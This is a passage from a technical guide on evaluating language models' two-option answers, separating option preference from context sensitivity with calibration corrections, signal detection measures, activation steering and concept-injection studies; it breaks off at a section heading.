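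With sampled replies, the evaluator should convert each order's counts to log-odds before averaging, though this can't fully undo saturation. In the example above, 20 draws per order might give 20 "umbrella" replies in the first order and 1 in the second. After adding half a count to each option, the log-odds are 3.7 and −2.6, which average 0.6 instead of 1.

When the model reasons before answering, the evaluator should average probabilities, rather than log-odds, over the reasoning texts within each order, because the model's actual rate of answering "umbrella" is an average of probabilities over all the reasoning it might write. The evaluator should then convert each order's average to log-odds and average the results over the orders.

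### Four ways to correct for a preference

Researchers have proposed several corrections that estimate a model's preference and divide it out of the probabilities, which is the same as subtracting it from the log-odds. These corrections remove different preferences, so one for letters won't help with a strong preference for a word.

#### Contextual calibration

*Calibrate Before Use* introduced this method in 2021 for GPT-2 and GPT-3:

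1. Replace the test input with something meaningless, such as "N/A", and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged.
2. Record the probability of each permitted answer. The study averaged over three meaningless inputs.
3. For each real input, divide the probability of each answer by its value from step 2.
4. Choose the answer with the highest ratio.

In one prompt for classifying film reviews, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8% when the review was "N/A". After the correction, a real review counts as positive only if "Positive" gets a probability above 61.8%. For another film-review prompt, moving the cut-off from 50% to 68% gave an accuracy of 94%, so the model had been separating good reviews from bad ones even though it called too many positive. Correcting with the "N/A" baseline raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

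#### Division by the answer's prior probability

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a similar correction in the same year, to deal with rival wordings:

score = P(answer | full prompt) / P(answer | short prompt for the same task)

The short prompt might be "The traveller should take a" (or "an"), with no forecast. An unusual wording has a low probability after both prompts, so its rarity largely cancels out. The method removes only the preferences that the model also shows with the short prompt, so if that prompt doesn't list the options, any preference for the first line or the letter A remains.

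#### PriDe

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* proposed PriDe in 2023 to remove preferences for letters and positions:

1. Take a small sample of the questions, such as 5%.
2. Show each one several times, rotating the options so that each appears once at every letter.
3. For each letter, average the log-probability over the rotations. Every letter has held every option once, so what remains is the preference for the letter and its position.
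4. Convert these averages to probabilities, and average them over the sampled questions.
5. Ask each remaining question once, and divide each letter's probability by the average from step 4.

In the pilot layouts, the log-odds of A were 3.0 when A was the umbrella and −0.8 when A was the coat. Their average, 1.1, is the combined preference for the letter A and the top line.

PriDe assumes that this preference is similar across questions. In the original tests, estimates from one subject worked reasonably well on others, but accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the subjects were very different. The study recommends making new estimates in such cases.

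#### Rotation sums

Minder and colleagues showed every question in all four rotations, summed each option's log-probabilities, and chose the option with the highest total. If the preference for a letter or position is constant, every option gains the same amount from it. This method requires more runs than PriDe but doesn't assume that different questions share the same preference. With two options, the method amounts to averaging the log-odds over both orders.

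#### What each correction removes

The pilot model favours the umbrella by 3.0 nats in the layout with "(A) umbrella" on the top line. Of this, 1.9 is for the word and 1.1 for the letter and position. If rain adds 0.5 and frost subtracts 0.5, the corrections give these log-odds for "umbrella":

| Correction | Preference removed | After rain | After frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
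| Contextual calibration | 3.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Division by prior, without an option list | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| PriDe or rotation sum | 1.1 | 2.4 | 1.4 |

Only contextual calibration changes the greedy answer to "coat" after frost. The other corrections work as intended but leave enough of the preference to keep accuracy at 50%. The difference between rain and frost is 1.0 in every row, so an evaluator who analyses log-odds from crossed items can estimate δ without any of these corrections. The corrections matter when the analysis uses the chosen answers, or when the model will be used to make choices.

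### How much the corrections help

Ok and colleagues compared several corrections across their 41 models and 12 benchmarks. The results below are for questions with at least three options. "Reversal" means multiplying each option's probability in one order by its probability in the reverse order. The accuracy gap is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy across the letters the correct answer can have.

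| Correction | Accuracy gap | Change in accuracy | Change in questions answered wrongly the same way in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Reversal | 8.2 | +2.8 | +6.2 |
| PriDe, then reversal | 5.3 | +2.9 | +6.6 |

PriDe narrowed the accuracy gap considerably, but the answer still changed with the order on almost the same share of questions. Reversal removed about a third of these changes, partly by making the model choose the same wrong option regardless of order, so more consistent answers are not necessarily more accurate.

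Reversal cancels any constant letter or position preference when there are two options. With four, it swaps A with D and B with C, so it can't cancel a preference for the outer letters over the inner ones. Reversal also combines both orders into a single answer, so that answer can't change with the order, and its consistency isn't evidence that the model has become less biased.

### What subtracting a baseline can't fix

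Correcting for the baseline removes an option preference only if that preference is the same in the baseline and test prompts. In *Calibrate Before Use*, reordering four worked examples changed GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. A baseline measured with one arrangement of the prompt may therefore be wrong for another.

Suppose real forecasts are long, and length alone adds 0.8 to the log-odds of "umbrella". The log-odds are then 4.3 after rain and 3.3 after frost. If the baseline is 3.0, measured with a short neutral sentence, subtracting it leaves 1.3 and 0.3, so the corrected greedy answer is still "umbrella" both times. Measuring the baseline with a neutral text as long as the forecasts would remove the effect of length.

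If only the frost forecasts are long, the log-odds are 3.5 after rain and 3.3 after frost, and the measured effect shrinks from 1.0 to 0.2. Subtracting the same baseline from both values can't restore the lost effect. The evaluator would need a separate, matched baseline for each forecast or, better, forecasts of equal length.

### The dispute over grammar judgments

A disagreement about whether language models know English grammar shows how much the readout can matter. In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked three versions of GPT-3 whether 80 English sentences, covering eight grammatical phenomena, were grammatically correct. According to the review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models' accuracy was above chance but low, and they did better on grammatical sentences than on ungrammatical ones. They also tended to say "yes" and often changed their answers when asked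 again, unlike the people tested. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models failed to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, disagreed. They paired each sentence with a near-identical one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and checked which of the two the model gave a higher probability. For example, a model that has learned English agreement should find "Every child has studied" more probable than "Every child have studied". The models were at or near 100% on every phenomenon except centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. People scored only 47.1% on those sentences. The differences in probability also tracked human judgments of individual sentences, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for two of the models. (The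 sign is negative because the measure was how improbable a sentence was.)

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. For instance, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study had marked as ungrammatical.

Hu and colleagues also objected that people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had written free replies for the researchers to score. When they gave four models the same two-option question as the people, the "yes" bias disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people by the original answer key, but text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 stayed near chance.

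On that version of the test, text-davinci-003 no longer favoured "yes" but still couldn't answer the question reliably, so an option preference can't explain its low score. Its sentence probabilities reflected the grammatical differences, but its answers about grammar mostly didn't.

Leivada and colleagues replied in 2024 that people don't need a matched pair to judge a sentence, so a model that does need one already differs from people. They also argued that if probability reveals grammatical knowledge, some cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

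*What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (Hu, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) explains why such a cut-off may not exist. A sentence's probability depends on what it says as well as on its grammar. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", because people rarely write about several moons. A matched pair holds the meaning nearly constant, which makes the effect of grammar visible, and crossed items use the same logic. Tests on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese supported the paper's account, including its prediction that unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences would overlap in probability.

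This addresses the argument about cut-offs but not the point that people can judge single sentences. By 2024, GPT-4 could also judge single sentences, and it was more accurate than people when scored against the critics' own answer key.

Scoring free replies caused further disagreement. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examined replies from a later comprehension study by some of the same critics. Two coders judged that 25% of the open-ended replies had been scored wrongly or too harshly. Some of these replies gave an unexpected answer with a sound justification, and others gave the expected answer but added incorrect material.

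Whether the two readouts measure the same ability depends partly on what counts as knowing grammar. To answer "Is this sentence grammatical?", a model must tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but it must also understand the question and report a judgment. Hu and Levy compared sentence and word probabilities with answers to such questions in six models. The probabilities generally gave similar or better results, and the two readouts agreed less the further the question was from next-word prediction. They conclude that a poor answer to a question about language doesn't show that the model lacks the underlying knowledge.

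Hu and Frank found that the gap between easier and more demanding readouts was larger in smaller models and in models with less training. Comparing a small model with a large one by their answers alone could therefore exaggerate the difference in what they have learned. But choosing between fixed options can also be harder than producing an answer. Hu and Frank cite work by West and colleagues in which models did worse at choosing, possibly because the wrong options were designed to be tempting.

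Probabilities are better evidence than answers of whether a model has picked up a grammatical distinction, but to find out whether it can judge grammar when asked, it is better to use its answers.

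## Separating sensitivity from response bias in the analysis

Accuracy depends both on how well the answers distinguish rain from frost and on how strongly the model prefers "umbrella" whatever the forecast. The analysis should report these separately. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on human perception, provides a measure of each. Logistic regression also estimates both and handles differences between items better.

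### Sensitivity and criterion

The theory assumes that each prompt supplies some amount of evidence for "umbrella", and that the model gives that answer when the evidence exceeds a threshold, c. The evidence varies from trial to trial. In the standard version it follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on d′/2 after rain and on −d′/2 after frost. The two rates of "umbrella" are then

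after rain: Φ(d′/2 − c)

after frost: Φ(−d′/2 − c)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same pair of equations to model yes/no answers in a test of recognition memory.

The distance between the two centres, d′, is the sensitivity, and c is the criterion. To calculate them from data, let H (the hit rate) be the share of "umbrella" answers after rain, let F (the false-alarm rate) be the share after frost, and let z be the inverse of Φ:

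d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

With b = 4 and δ = 1, H is 98.9% and F is 97.1%, so the z values are 2.29 and 1.89. That gives d′ = 0.40 and c = −2.09. The negative criterion means that the model answers "umbrella" on very little evidence.

| b | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.2% | 0.62 | 0 |
| 1 | 59.8% | 0.59 | −0.61 |
| 2 | 55.3% | 0.53 | −1.17 |
| 3 | 52.3% | 0.46 | −1.66 |
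| 4 | 50.9% | 0.40 | −2.09 |

The forecast moves the log-odds by the same amount in every row (δ = 1). Even so, d′ falls by about a third from the top row to the bottom, though the margin of accuracy above 50% shrinks far more, about 13-fold.

The two scales differ because d′ assumes normal noise, while the difference in log-odds assumes logistic noise. Sampling a token from softmax probabilities is equivalent to adding logistic noise to the log-odds and checking whether the result is above zero, so the difference in log-odds is the better measure for sampled one-token answers. The logistic distribution has heavier tails than the normal, so the scales differ most when the rates are close to 0 or 1. If a model at b = 0 and one at b = 4 had the same difference in log-odds, an evaluator using d′ would conclude that the first was about 50% more sensitive. The advantage of d′ is that it allows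 comparison with a large literature on human judgment.

### Rates of 0% or 100%

If the model answers "umbrella" every time, z(H) is infinite. The usual remedy is again to add half a count to each answer, which signal detection researchers call the log-linear correction:

corrected rate = (count + 0.5) / (trials + 1)

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, applied the correction only to rates of exactly 0 or 1. Dong and colleagues apply it to every rate. The choice matters in small samples. If the model answers "umbrella" in 20 of 20 trials after a rain forecast and 19 of 20 after a frost forecast, correcting only the first rate gives d′ = 0.34 and correcting both gives 0.52. Correcting both is more consistent because it treats the two forecasts alike.

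The correction can also create a false effect when the forecasts have different numbers of trials. A model that answers "umbrella" after all 40 rain forecasts and all 20 frost forecasts gets d′ = 0.27. With equal numbers of trials, d′ is 0 and c depends only on the sample size. It is −1.98 with 20 trials per forecast and −2.58 with 100. Neither number is very informative about the model, so the evaluator should report such an item as saturated and give the raw counts.

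### The equivalent regression

A logistic regression can estimate the preference and the context effect together, with separate values for each item:

log-odds of "umbrella" on item i = b_i + δ_i × forecast + k × order

The forecast variable is ½ for rain and −½ for frost, and the order variable is 1 when the umbrella comes first and −1 when it comes second. With this coding, the intercept b_i and the slope δ_i mean the same as b and δ in the additive model.

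| Term | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| b_i | Which option does the model favour on this item, and how strongly? |
| Average of the δ_i | Does the forecast move the answers in the expected direction? |
| Spread of the δ_i | Does the forecast matter more on some items than on others? |
| k | Does the model favour the option that comes first? |
| Forecast × order (an added term) | Does the order change the effect of the forecast? |
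| Forecast × model (an added term) | Does the forecast move one model more than another? |

To find out whether context matters, an evaluator should therefore test the average slope. A large intercept is not evidence for or against a context effect, but it makes the slope harder to estimate from sampled answers. Replacing the sigmoid with Φ makes the model a probit regression with intercept −c and slope d′.

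When answers are sampled, there may be too few per item to estimate each item separately. A mixed-effects regression deals with this by assuming that the items' intercepts and slopes come from common distributions, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. The slopes should be allowed to vary between items, because otherwise the standard error leaves out that variation and the result looks more general than it is.

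Giving each item its own unrestricted intercept is risky when replies are scarce. With only one reply per forecast, an ordinary logistic regression of this kind overestimates the shared δ by a factor of about two. A simpler method avoids the problem by using only the items whose answer changed:

δ ≈ ln (items that changed in the right direction / items that changed in the wrong direction)

With b = 4 and δ = 1, about 290 of 10,000 items would get "umbrella" after rain and "coat" after frost, and about 107 would get the reverse. The natural logarithm of 290/107 is 1.0, which equals δ. The preference cancels exactly in this ratio, even if it differs between items, as long as δ is the same for all of them. But the other 96% of items contribute nothing to the estimate, so the method doesn't reduce the number of trials needed. It also requires sampled replies.

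### The same tool in opposite states

Dong and colleagues applied this approach to 44 open models with a test called FlipAct. Each question describes a physical situation and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. The tools come in opposing pairs, and each appears in a state it fixes and a state it worsens. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while an industrial dehumidifier does the opposite. All four questions require the same knowledge of what the tools do, so only the state of the room decides the answer. These are crossed items with "yes" and "no" as the options.

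FlipAct also grades the evidence. A rule counts how many steps closer to normal the tool would bring the situation, from −3 to 3, and "yes" is correct when the score is above 0. A very dry room is two steps from normal, so a humidifier that adds two steps of moisture scores 2. A dehumidifier that removes three steps would leave the room five steps from normal, so it scores −3. For each model, the researchers fitted

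log-odds of "yes" = a × (score − t)

The slope a is the sensitivity. The criterion is the crossing point t, the score at which the model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no". A positive t means the model needs more evidence than it should to endorse an action.

The crossing point equals the option preference divided by the sensitivity, with the sign reversed, so it depends on both. With b = 4 and δ = 1, the forecast model would reach even odds only at a forecast value of −4, which is eight times as strong as the frost forecast. If a model becomes more sensitive while its preference stays the same, its crossing point moves towards zero. This explains part of a trend in FlipAct, where larger models in the same family tended to have crossing points closer to zero.

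Sensitivity mostly rose with size within a model family. For example, it was 0.34 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 and 0.58 for the 32-billion-parameter version. With reasoning off, 18 of the 21 models whose crossing point the researchers could estimate well were too reluctant to answer "yes". Size didn't determine the criterion, since two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had crossing points of 2.18 and −1.10.

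The fitted curve describes the data only roughly. The median rate of "yes" was 13–17% for negative scores, 40% at zero and 43–52% for positive scores, so the models responded to whether a tool would help but hardly to how much it would help. For 9 of the 21 models, the rate never reached 50%, so their crossing points come from extending the curve beyond the data. Dong and colleagues therefore rely only on the crossing point's sign and on how it ranks the models.

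Signal detection also distinguishes Gemma-2-9b from Phi-3.5-mini on When2Call, the benchmark about calling a software tool. Their accuracies were nearly equal, but c was 0.76 for Gemma and −0.64 for Phi, where a positive value means a bias against calling the tool. On this benchmark, Gemma should call the tool more often and Phi less often.

That advice doesn't carry over to other tests. Phi was reluctant on FlipAct, with a crossing point of 1.85. Across 18 models, the criterion on FlipAct was almost uncorrelated with the criterion on When2Call (−0.01), whereas sensitivity on the two tests correlated at 0.67. Sensitivity also agreed on two of the other three benchmarks. A measured criterion therefore describes how a model behaves on a particular test, while sensitivity is somewhat more general.

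### A preference for "no"

A criterion combines every reason for favouring one answer, including a preference for the word "no". To measure that preference, Dong and colleagues gave 16 of the models three reversed wordings, such as asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. After recoding the answers so that each showed whether the model endorsed the action, they split the crossing point into two parts:

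original wording: threshold for acting + preference for "no"

reversed wording: threshold for acting − preference for "no"

For Qwen3-14B, the crossing point of 2.62 under the original wording is the sum of a threshold of 2.04 and a preference of 0.58, so the model's tendency not to endorse the tool came mainly from its threshold. GLM-4-32B had a similar crossing point, 2.56, but a threshold of −0.86 and a preference of 3.42. Its preference for "no" made it endorse tools too rarely under the original wording and too readily under the reversed wordings.

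Three Qwen3.5 models behaved like GLM-4-32B. The other twelve models remained reluctant after the researchers removed the preference for "no". Several of them answered "yes" to 75–90% of the reversed questions, as genuine reluctance to act would produce. Some estimates lie outside the range of the scores, so the split shows which explanation fits better but not the exact size of each part.

### Moving the criterion without changing sensitivity

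If sensitivity and criterion are separate, we should be able to change one without changing the other. Dong and colleagues tried this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state while it runs. They derived the vector from the model's own "yes" and "no" answers, without using the correct answers. On When2Call, steering made Mistral-Small-24B call the tool on 55% of examples, up from 37%. Its criterion moved from 0.39 to −0.13, and its accuracy fell by about three points.

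This experiment can't show that sensitivity stays constant, because the researchers chose the steering strength from settings that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. A second experiment is a better test. The researchers trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, then tested the trained models, without steering, on FlipAct questions about situations and tools not seen in training.

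| Model | Slope | Crossing point | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 → 0.55 | 2.33 → −2.11 | 60% → 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 → 0.73 | 1.88 → 0.86 | 65% → 70% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 0.36 → 0.35 | 2.17 → 0.30 | 59% → 61% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 → 0.42 | 3.47 → 0.19 | 59% → 62% |

The crossing point fell in all four models, though the drop for Gemma wasn't quite significant. None of the changes in slope was significant. For Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, the data also rule out a change larger than 0.12. The data for the other two models were too noisy to rule that out, and the drop of 0.17 in Mistral's slope may be real. Results on five other benchmarks are more reassuring, because a measure of sensitivity that doesn't depend on the criterion stayed within 0.02 of its original value in every case.

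Under the reversed wordings, most of the shift changed direction, so on FlipAct the training had mainly taught the models to favour "yes". Its effect on accuracy depended on how each model answered before training. On the When2Tool benchmark, Mistral already answered "yes" on nearly every example where it needed a tool, so making "yes" more likely mostly added false alarms and lowered its accuracy by about ten points.

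Training on the correct answers raised the slope by about 0.5 to 1.2 and brought the crossing point close to zero. It raised FlipAct accuracy by 17 to 24 points, far more than the one to five points gained from moving the criterion. Because training changed both the slope and the crossing point, a rise in accuracy after training doesn't by itself show that a model has become better at distinguishing the two contexts.

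### Models that almost always give one answer

Separating sensitivity from response bias matters most when a model's answers barely vary. In a pilot for *Represented but misread*, Laubrock asked four commercial models whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Each model called at most 16% of the AI-written messages "AI", so all four seemed unable to recognise them.

Their confidence ratings showed more variation. The AUC, a common summary of such ratings, is the probability that a randomly chosen AI message gets a higher rating for "AI" than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 means chance. Across five versions of the prompt, it ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.20 to 0.34 for GPT-5.4-mini. Opus could tell the messages apart but rarely said "AI", while GPT-5.4-mini tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI ones.

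The main study used six open base models and their post-trained versions on three sets of texts: chat messages, newspaper articles and textbook summaries. In 23 of the resulting 36 conditions, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. Laubrock therefore calculated sensitivity from the log-odds of the two answers, using

d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

The AUC-based d′ measures something different from the d′ based on sampled answers. If the log-odds are 4.5 after every rain forecast and 3.5 after every frost forecast, the AUC is 1 because rain always scores higher, but sampled answers from the same model give d′ = 0.40. The noise in the sampled version comes from drawing the answers, while the noise in the AUC version comes from differences between the texts. If the items' preferences had a standard deviation of 2 nats, a context effect of 1 nat would give an AUC-based d′ of only 0.5.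 Results from the two methods therefore aren't comparable. With crossed items, averaging the log-odds differences within items avoids this problem.

Laubrock also tested whether changes that should affect only the criterion leave sensitivity unchanged. Reversing the order of the two options moved c by 0.78 on average and d′ by 0.16. In an extreme case, the base version of OLMo 2 called 89% of the chat messages "AI" with one order and none of them with the other. Telling the models that 80% rather than 20% of the texts were AI-written moved c by 1.19 on average and d′ by 0.14.

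These are averages of absolute changes, so noise alone would make them positive, and the changes in d′ had no consistent direction. But not all of the changes were noise, because the 95% interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 of 72 comparisons between the stated shares. The separation between criterion and sensitivity is therefore a good approximation, so it is safest to compare models on identical prompts and average over both orders.

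### Sensitivity below zero

A constant preference can push accuracy down to 50%, but not below it. It adds the same amount to the log-odds of "umbrella" after rain and after frost, so whichever was higher stays higher. If frost makes "umbrella" more likely than rain does on the same item, something other than a constant preference must be shifting the answer in the wrong direction.

In Laubrock's tests of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5 answered "False" to almost every statement. Their answers alone showed the same bias and an accuracy near 50% in both models. But d′ was 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus, so the bias was hiding some ability in OLMo 2 and a systematic error in Apertus. A randomly chosen true statement had higher log-odds of "True" than a randomly chosen false one about 71% of the time in OLMo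 2 and only 27% of the time in Apertus. Without the preference for "False", OLMo 2 would get roughly two-thirds of the statements right and Apertus roughly one-third.

The error probably came from ignoring the word "not". Laubrock trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to recognise true statements without negation. In both base models, the probe sorted negated statements the wrong way round, as if the models represented only whether the city and the country belonged together. Laubrock didn't check whether the answers to individual statements followed this pattern. A probe trained on the negated statements separated them perfectly, so the information needed for a correct answer was present. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, d′ rose to 3.36 in OLMo 2 and to the highest measurable value, 4.54, in Apertus.

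Negative sensitivity can also depend on the choice of items. On the authorship task, Laubrock added about 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to the training data of OLMo 2. The model then had a d′ of 4.28 on new texts of the same kind and 1.39 on textbook summaries, but −0.58 on chat messages. Without the extra judgments, its d′ on the chats was 0.04. The features that marked AI-written news tended to mark human-written chats, so a rule that worked on the news texts failed on the chats.

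Before concluding that a model responds to the context in the wrong direction, an evaluator should check the answer key and the balance of the design. If the umbrella is listed first more often after frost than after rain, a preference for the first option will raise the rate of "umbrella" answers after frost relative to rain, which can produce a negative d′. Chance can also produce one. In the opening example, with 100 trials per forecast, a few different answers would have reversed the sign.

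### When the two kinds of evidence vary by different amounts

The standard formula for d′ assumes that the evidence is equally variable in both contexts. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on 168,000 answers that three small models gave to factual questions. Unlike in a two-option test, the models wrote their own answers. Correct answers counted as signal and incorrect ones as noise, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer. Sensitivity therefore meant how well a model's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

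To compare how much the evidence varied for correct and incorrect answers, Cacioli calculated z(H) and z(F) at many thresholds and plotted one against the other. Equal variances give a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, so the evidence varied more for correct answers. Most slopes were between about 0.5 and 0.85, and they were further below 1 in the two models trained to follow instructions than in the base model.

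When the slope isn't 1, a d′ calculated from a single pair of rates changes with the criterion. Dong and colleagues found an example in a test that did use "yes" and "no". After Qwen3-8B learned to imitate its steered copy, its d′ on a benchmark called QuestBench rose by 0.72, a large increase, even though its AUC fell slightly, by 0.012. Its criterion had also moved by 1.99. The slope was 1.42, so the increase in d′ came from moving the criterion along a curve that didn't fit the formula's assumption of a slope of 1.

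An alternative measure allows for unequal variances:

d_a = √[2 / (1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the slope. (Cacioli prints the formula with s multiplying z(H), which is correct only if s is the reciprocal of the slope.) Estimating the slope requires pairs of rates at several thresholds. An evaluator with token probabilities can instead use the AUC, which doesn't assume a particular distribution. Cacioli's results for Mistral-7B favour the AUC, because it hardly changed when the evidence was grouped differently, while d_a changed by 0.45 on average.

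Unequal variances also create an exception to the rule about negative sensitivity. In a pooled analysis, a constant preference can reverse the sign of d′ if the context pushes some items in the wrong direction. For example, a model's log-odds of "umbrella" might equal b after frost on every item. Rain raises them by 3 on half the items and lowers them by 1 on the other half, for an average effect of 1.

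| | "Umbrella" after rain | "Umbrella" after frost | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 61.1% | 50.0% | 0.28 |
| b = 4 | 97.6% | 98.2% | −0.12 |

With the strong preference, the items that rain pushes up have almost no room to rise, while those it pushes down can still fall, so the effect looks small and reversed in the pooled rates. Computing the log-odds difference within each item and then averaging gives 1 in both rows. A slightly negative d′ from a nearly saturated model is therefore weak evidence that the model misreads the context, unless the log-odds for individual items also shift in the wrong direction.

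### Temperature changes both quantities

The additive model predicts that changing the temperature to get around a strong preference will change d′ as well as the criterion, because temperature divides b and δ by the same number. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 doubles d′ from 0.62 to 1.23 when b = 0. When b = 4, it raises d′ from 0.40 to 0.55 and moves c from −2.1 to −3.4. An AUC calculated from the log-odds of fixed prompts stays the same, because dividing every value by the same number doesn't change their order.

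In a planned test, Cacioli found that temperature does more than shift the criterion. As temperature rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the criterion moved as expected, but the AUC also rose, by 0.07 to 0.15. The rise didn't reflect greater knowledge, since on one set of questions the accuracy of the base version of Llama 3 8B fell from 59.2% to 33.6% while its AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86. Temperature changes which answers a model writes as well as their probabilities, so the AUC at each setting was calculated on a different set of right and wrong answers. This result may not apply to two-option tests, where the possible answers are fixed.

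The study is also limited to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a manual check found that the scoring program had marked many correct answers as wrong. Its evidence measure also gives higher scores to fluent wording, and the models often assigned higher probability to their own wrong answers than to correct answers from the answer key. Even so, both the algebra and the data suggest that changing the temperature does not adjust the criterion alone. Changing the prompt may not do so either. When Cacioli instructed the models to answer cautiously, the criterion moved by at most 0.11, while sensitivity fell by 0.11 to 0.25.

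## When the manipulation itself pushes the model towards one answer

Crossed items cancel an option preference only if it is equally strong in both contexts. Suppose an umbrella shop sponsors every rain forecast, and the frost forecasts have no sponsor. Reading the word "umbrella" may make the model more likely to write it, so the log-odds of "umbrella" would be higher after a rain forecast even if the model ignored the weather. The estimate of δ would be positive and accuracy would rise, but neither would show that the model had used the forecast.

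To check for this, the evaluator can show the same forecasts before a question unrelated to the weather, such as "Which word entered English first, 'umbrella' or 'coat'?" If switching from frost to rain raises the log-odds of "umbrella" by 1.0 on the original question and 0.8 on this one, probably only 0.2 of the original increase comes from the model using the forecast to answer the question.

In general, let g be the push that a treatment gives to one answer whatever the question, and s the effect specific to the target question. The log-odds of that answer are then:

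| Question | Without treatment | With treatment | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | b₁ | b₁ + g + s | g + s |
| Control | b₂ | b₂ + g | g |

Subtracting the control's shift from the target's leaves s. The model's existing preferences, b₁ and b₂, cancel when we compute each question's shift, and the push cancels when we subtract one shift from the other. Economists call this difference-in-differences. It works only if the treatment pushes the model equally on both questions, so the choice of control question matters.

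### Adding a concept to a model's activations

Much of the evidence about this problem comes from tests of whether a model notices a change to its own internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used a method called concept injection:

1. Record the model's activations, the numbers it computes at a chosen layer, for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread".
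2. Subtract the average activations for 100 other words. The result is a vector that roughly represents bread.
3. Multiply the vector by a chosen strength and add it to the activations while the model processes a new prompt.
4. Tell the model that a researcher injects a "thought" on half the trials, and ask whether it detects one.

At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 said it detected a thought and then named the right concept on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never said it detected one.

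Dong and colleagues used activation steering to make "yes" more likely on purpose. Concept injection is a form of activation steering, so it could easily do the same by accident. Suppose a model favours "no" by 4 nats, and every injection adds 4 nats to "yes" whatever the question. When asked whether it detects an injected thought, the model would answer "yes" on 50% of injected trials and 2% of the others. Its accuracy would be 74% and its d′ about 2.1, although it had detected nothing. Measures that separate sensitivity from a constant preference can't correct for this, because the injection changes the preference.

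### The yes/no test in Llama 3.1 8B

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2026) found almost exactly this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B. They injected ten concepts at eight layers and five strengths while the model read a short sentence such as "The door opens slowly." They then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought at that sentence, and recorded the log-odds of "YES" against "NO". Without an injection, the log-odds were −3.96, so "YES" had a probability of about 2%.

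The researchers subtracted this baseline and counted any result above zero as a detection. On this measure, accuracy reached 97.3% for the strongest injections at the first layer. But the subtraction removes only the preference the model had before the injection. It moves the cut-off to −3.96, so any push towards "YES" counts as a detection.

They then made the same injections before factual questions whose answer is "no", such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" In the setting with 97.3% accuracy, the log-odds of "YES" rose by 3.19 on the detection question and 3.22 on the factual questions. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the average difference between the two shifts was −0.01. The injections affected the model's answers, but there was no sign that the model was reporting them.

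The average shift of 3.19 also leaves the raw log-odds at −0.77, so on a trial with that shift, greedy decoding would still return "NO" and sampling would return "YES" only about 32% of the time. The 97.3% is therefore how often the log-odds rose, not how often the model would have said it detected something.

### Questions that a general push can't answer

Hahami and colleagues also asked comparative questions, where a push towards "YES" can't help. In one task, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. Each pair appeared twice, with the strengths swapped the second time, so "1" and "2" were each correct once. Accuracy reached 83% for strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, compared with 50% for guessing. In the other task, they altered one of ten sentences and asked which one they had altered. Accuracy reached 88%, compared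 with 10% for guessing.

These are the best results from 60 and 77 combinations of layer and strength. Both abilities largely disappeared with injection at later layers, and accuracy on the strength comparison averaged 47% for layers 15 to 30. Even so, a fixed preference for one number can't explain best results this high.

An injection could still bias the answers in a narrower way, by making a sentence stand out so that the model tends to name it whatever the question is. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, and when the researchers injected a concept at layer 2, every head at layer 3 increased its attention most at the altered sentence. Asking which sentence is longest, with the same injections, would show whether the model favours the altered sentence on that question too. Unlike the yes/no test, the comparative tasks establish that the answers depend on where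 and how strongly the researchers injected the concept.

### Opposite conclusions from the same numbers

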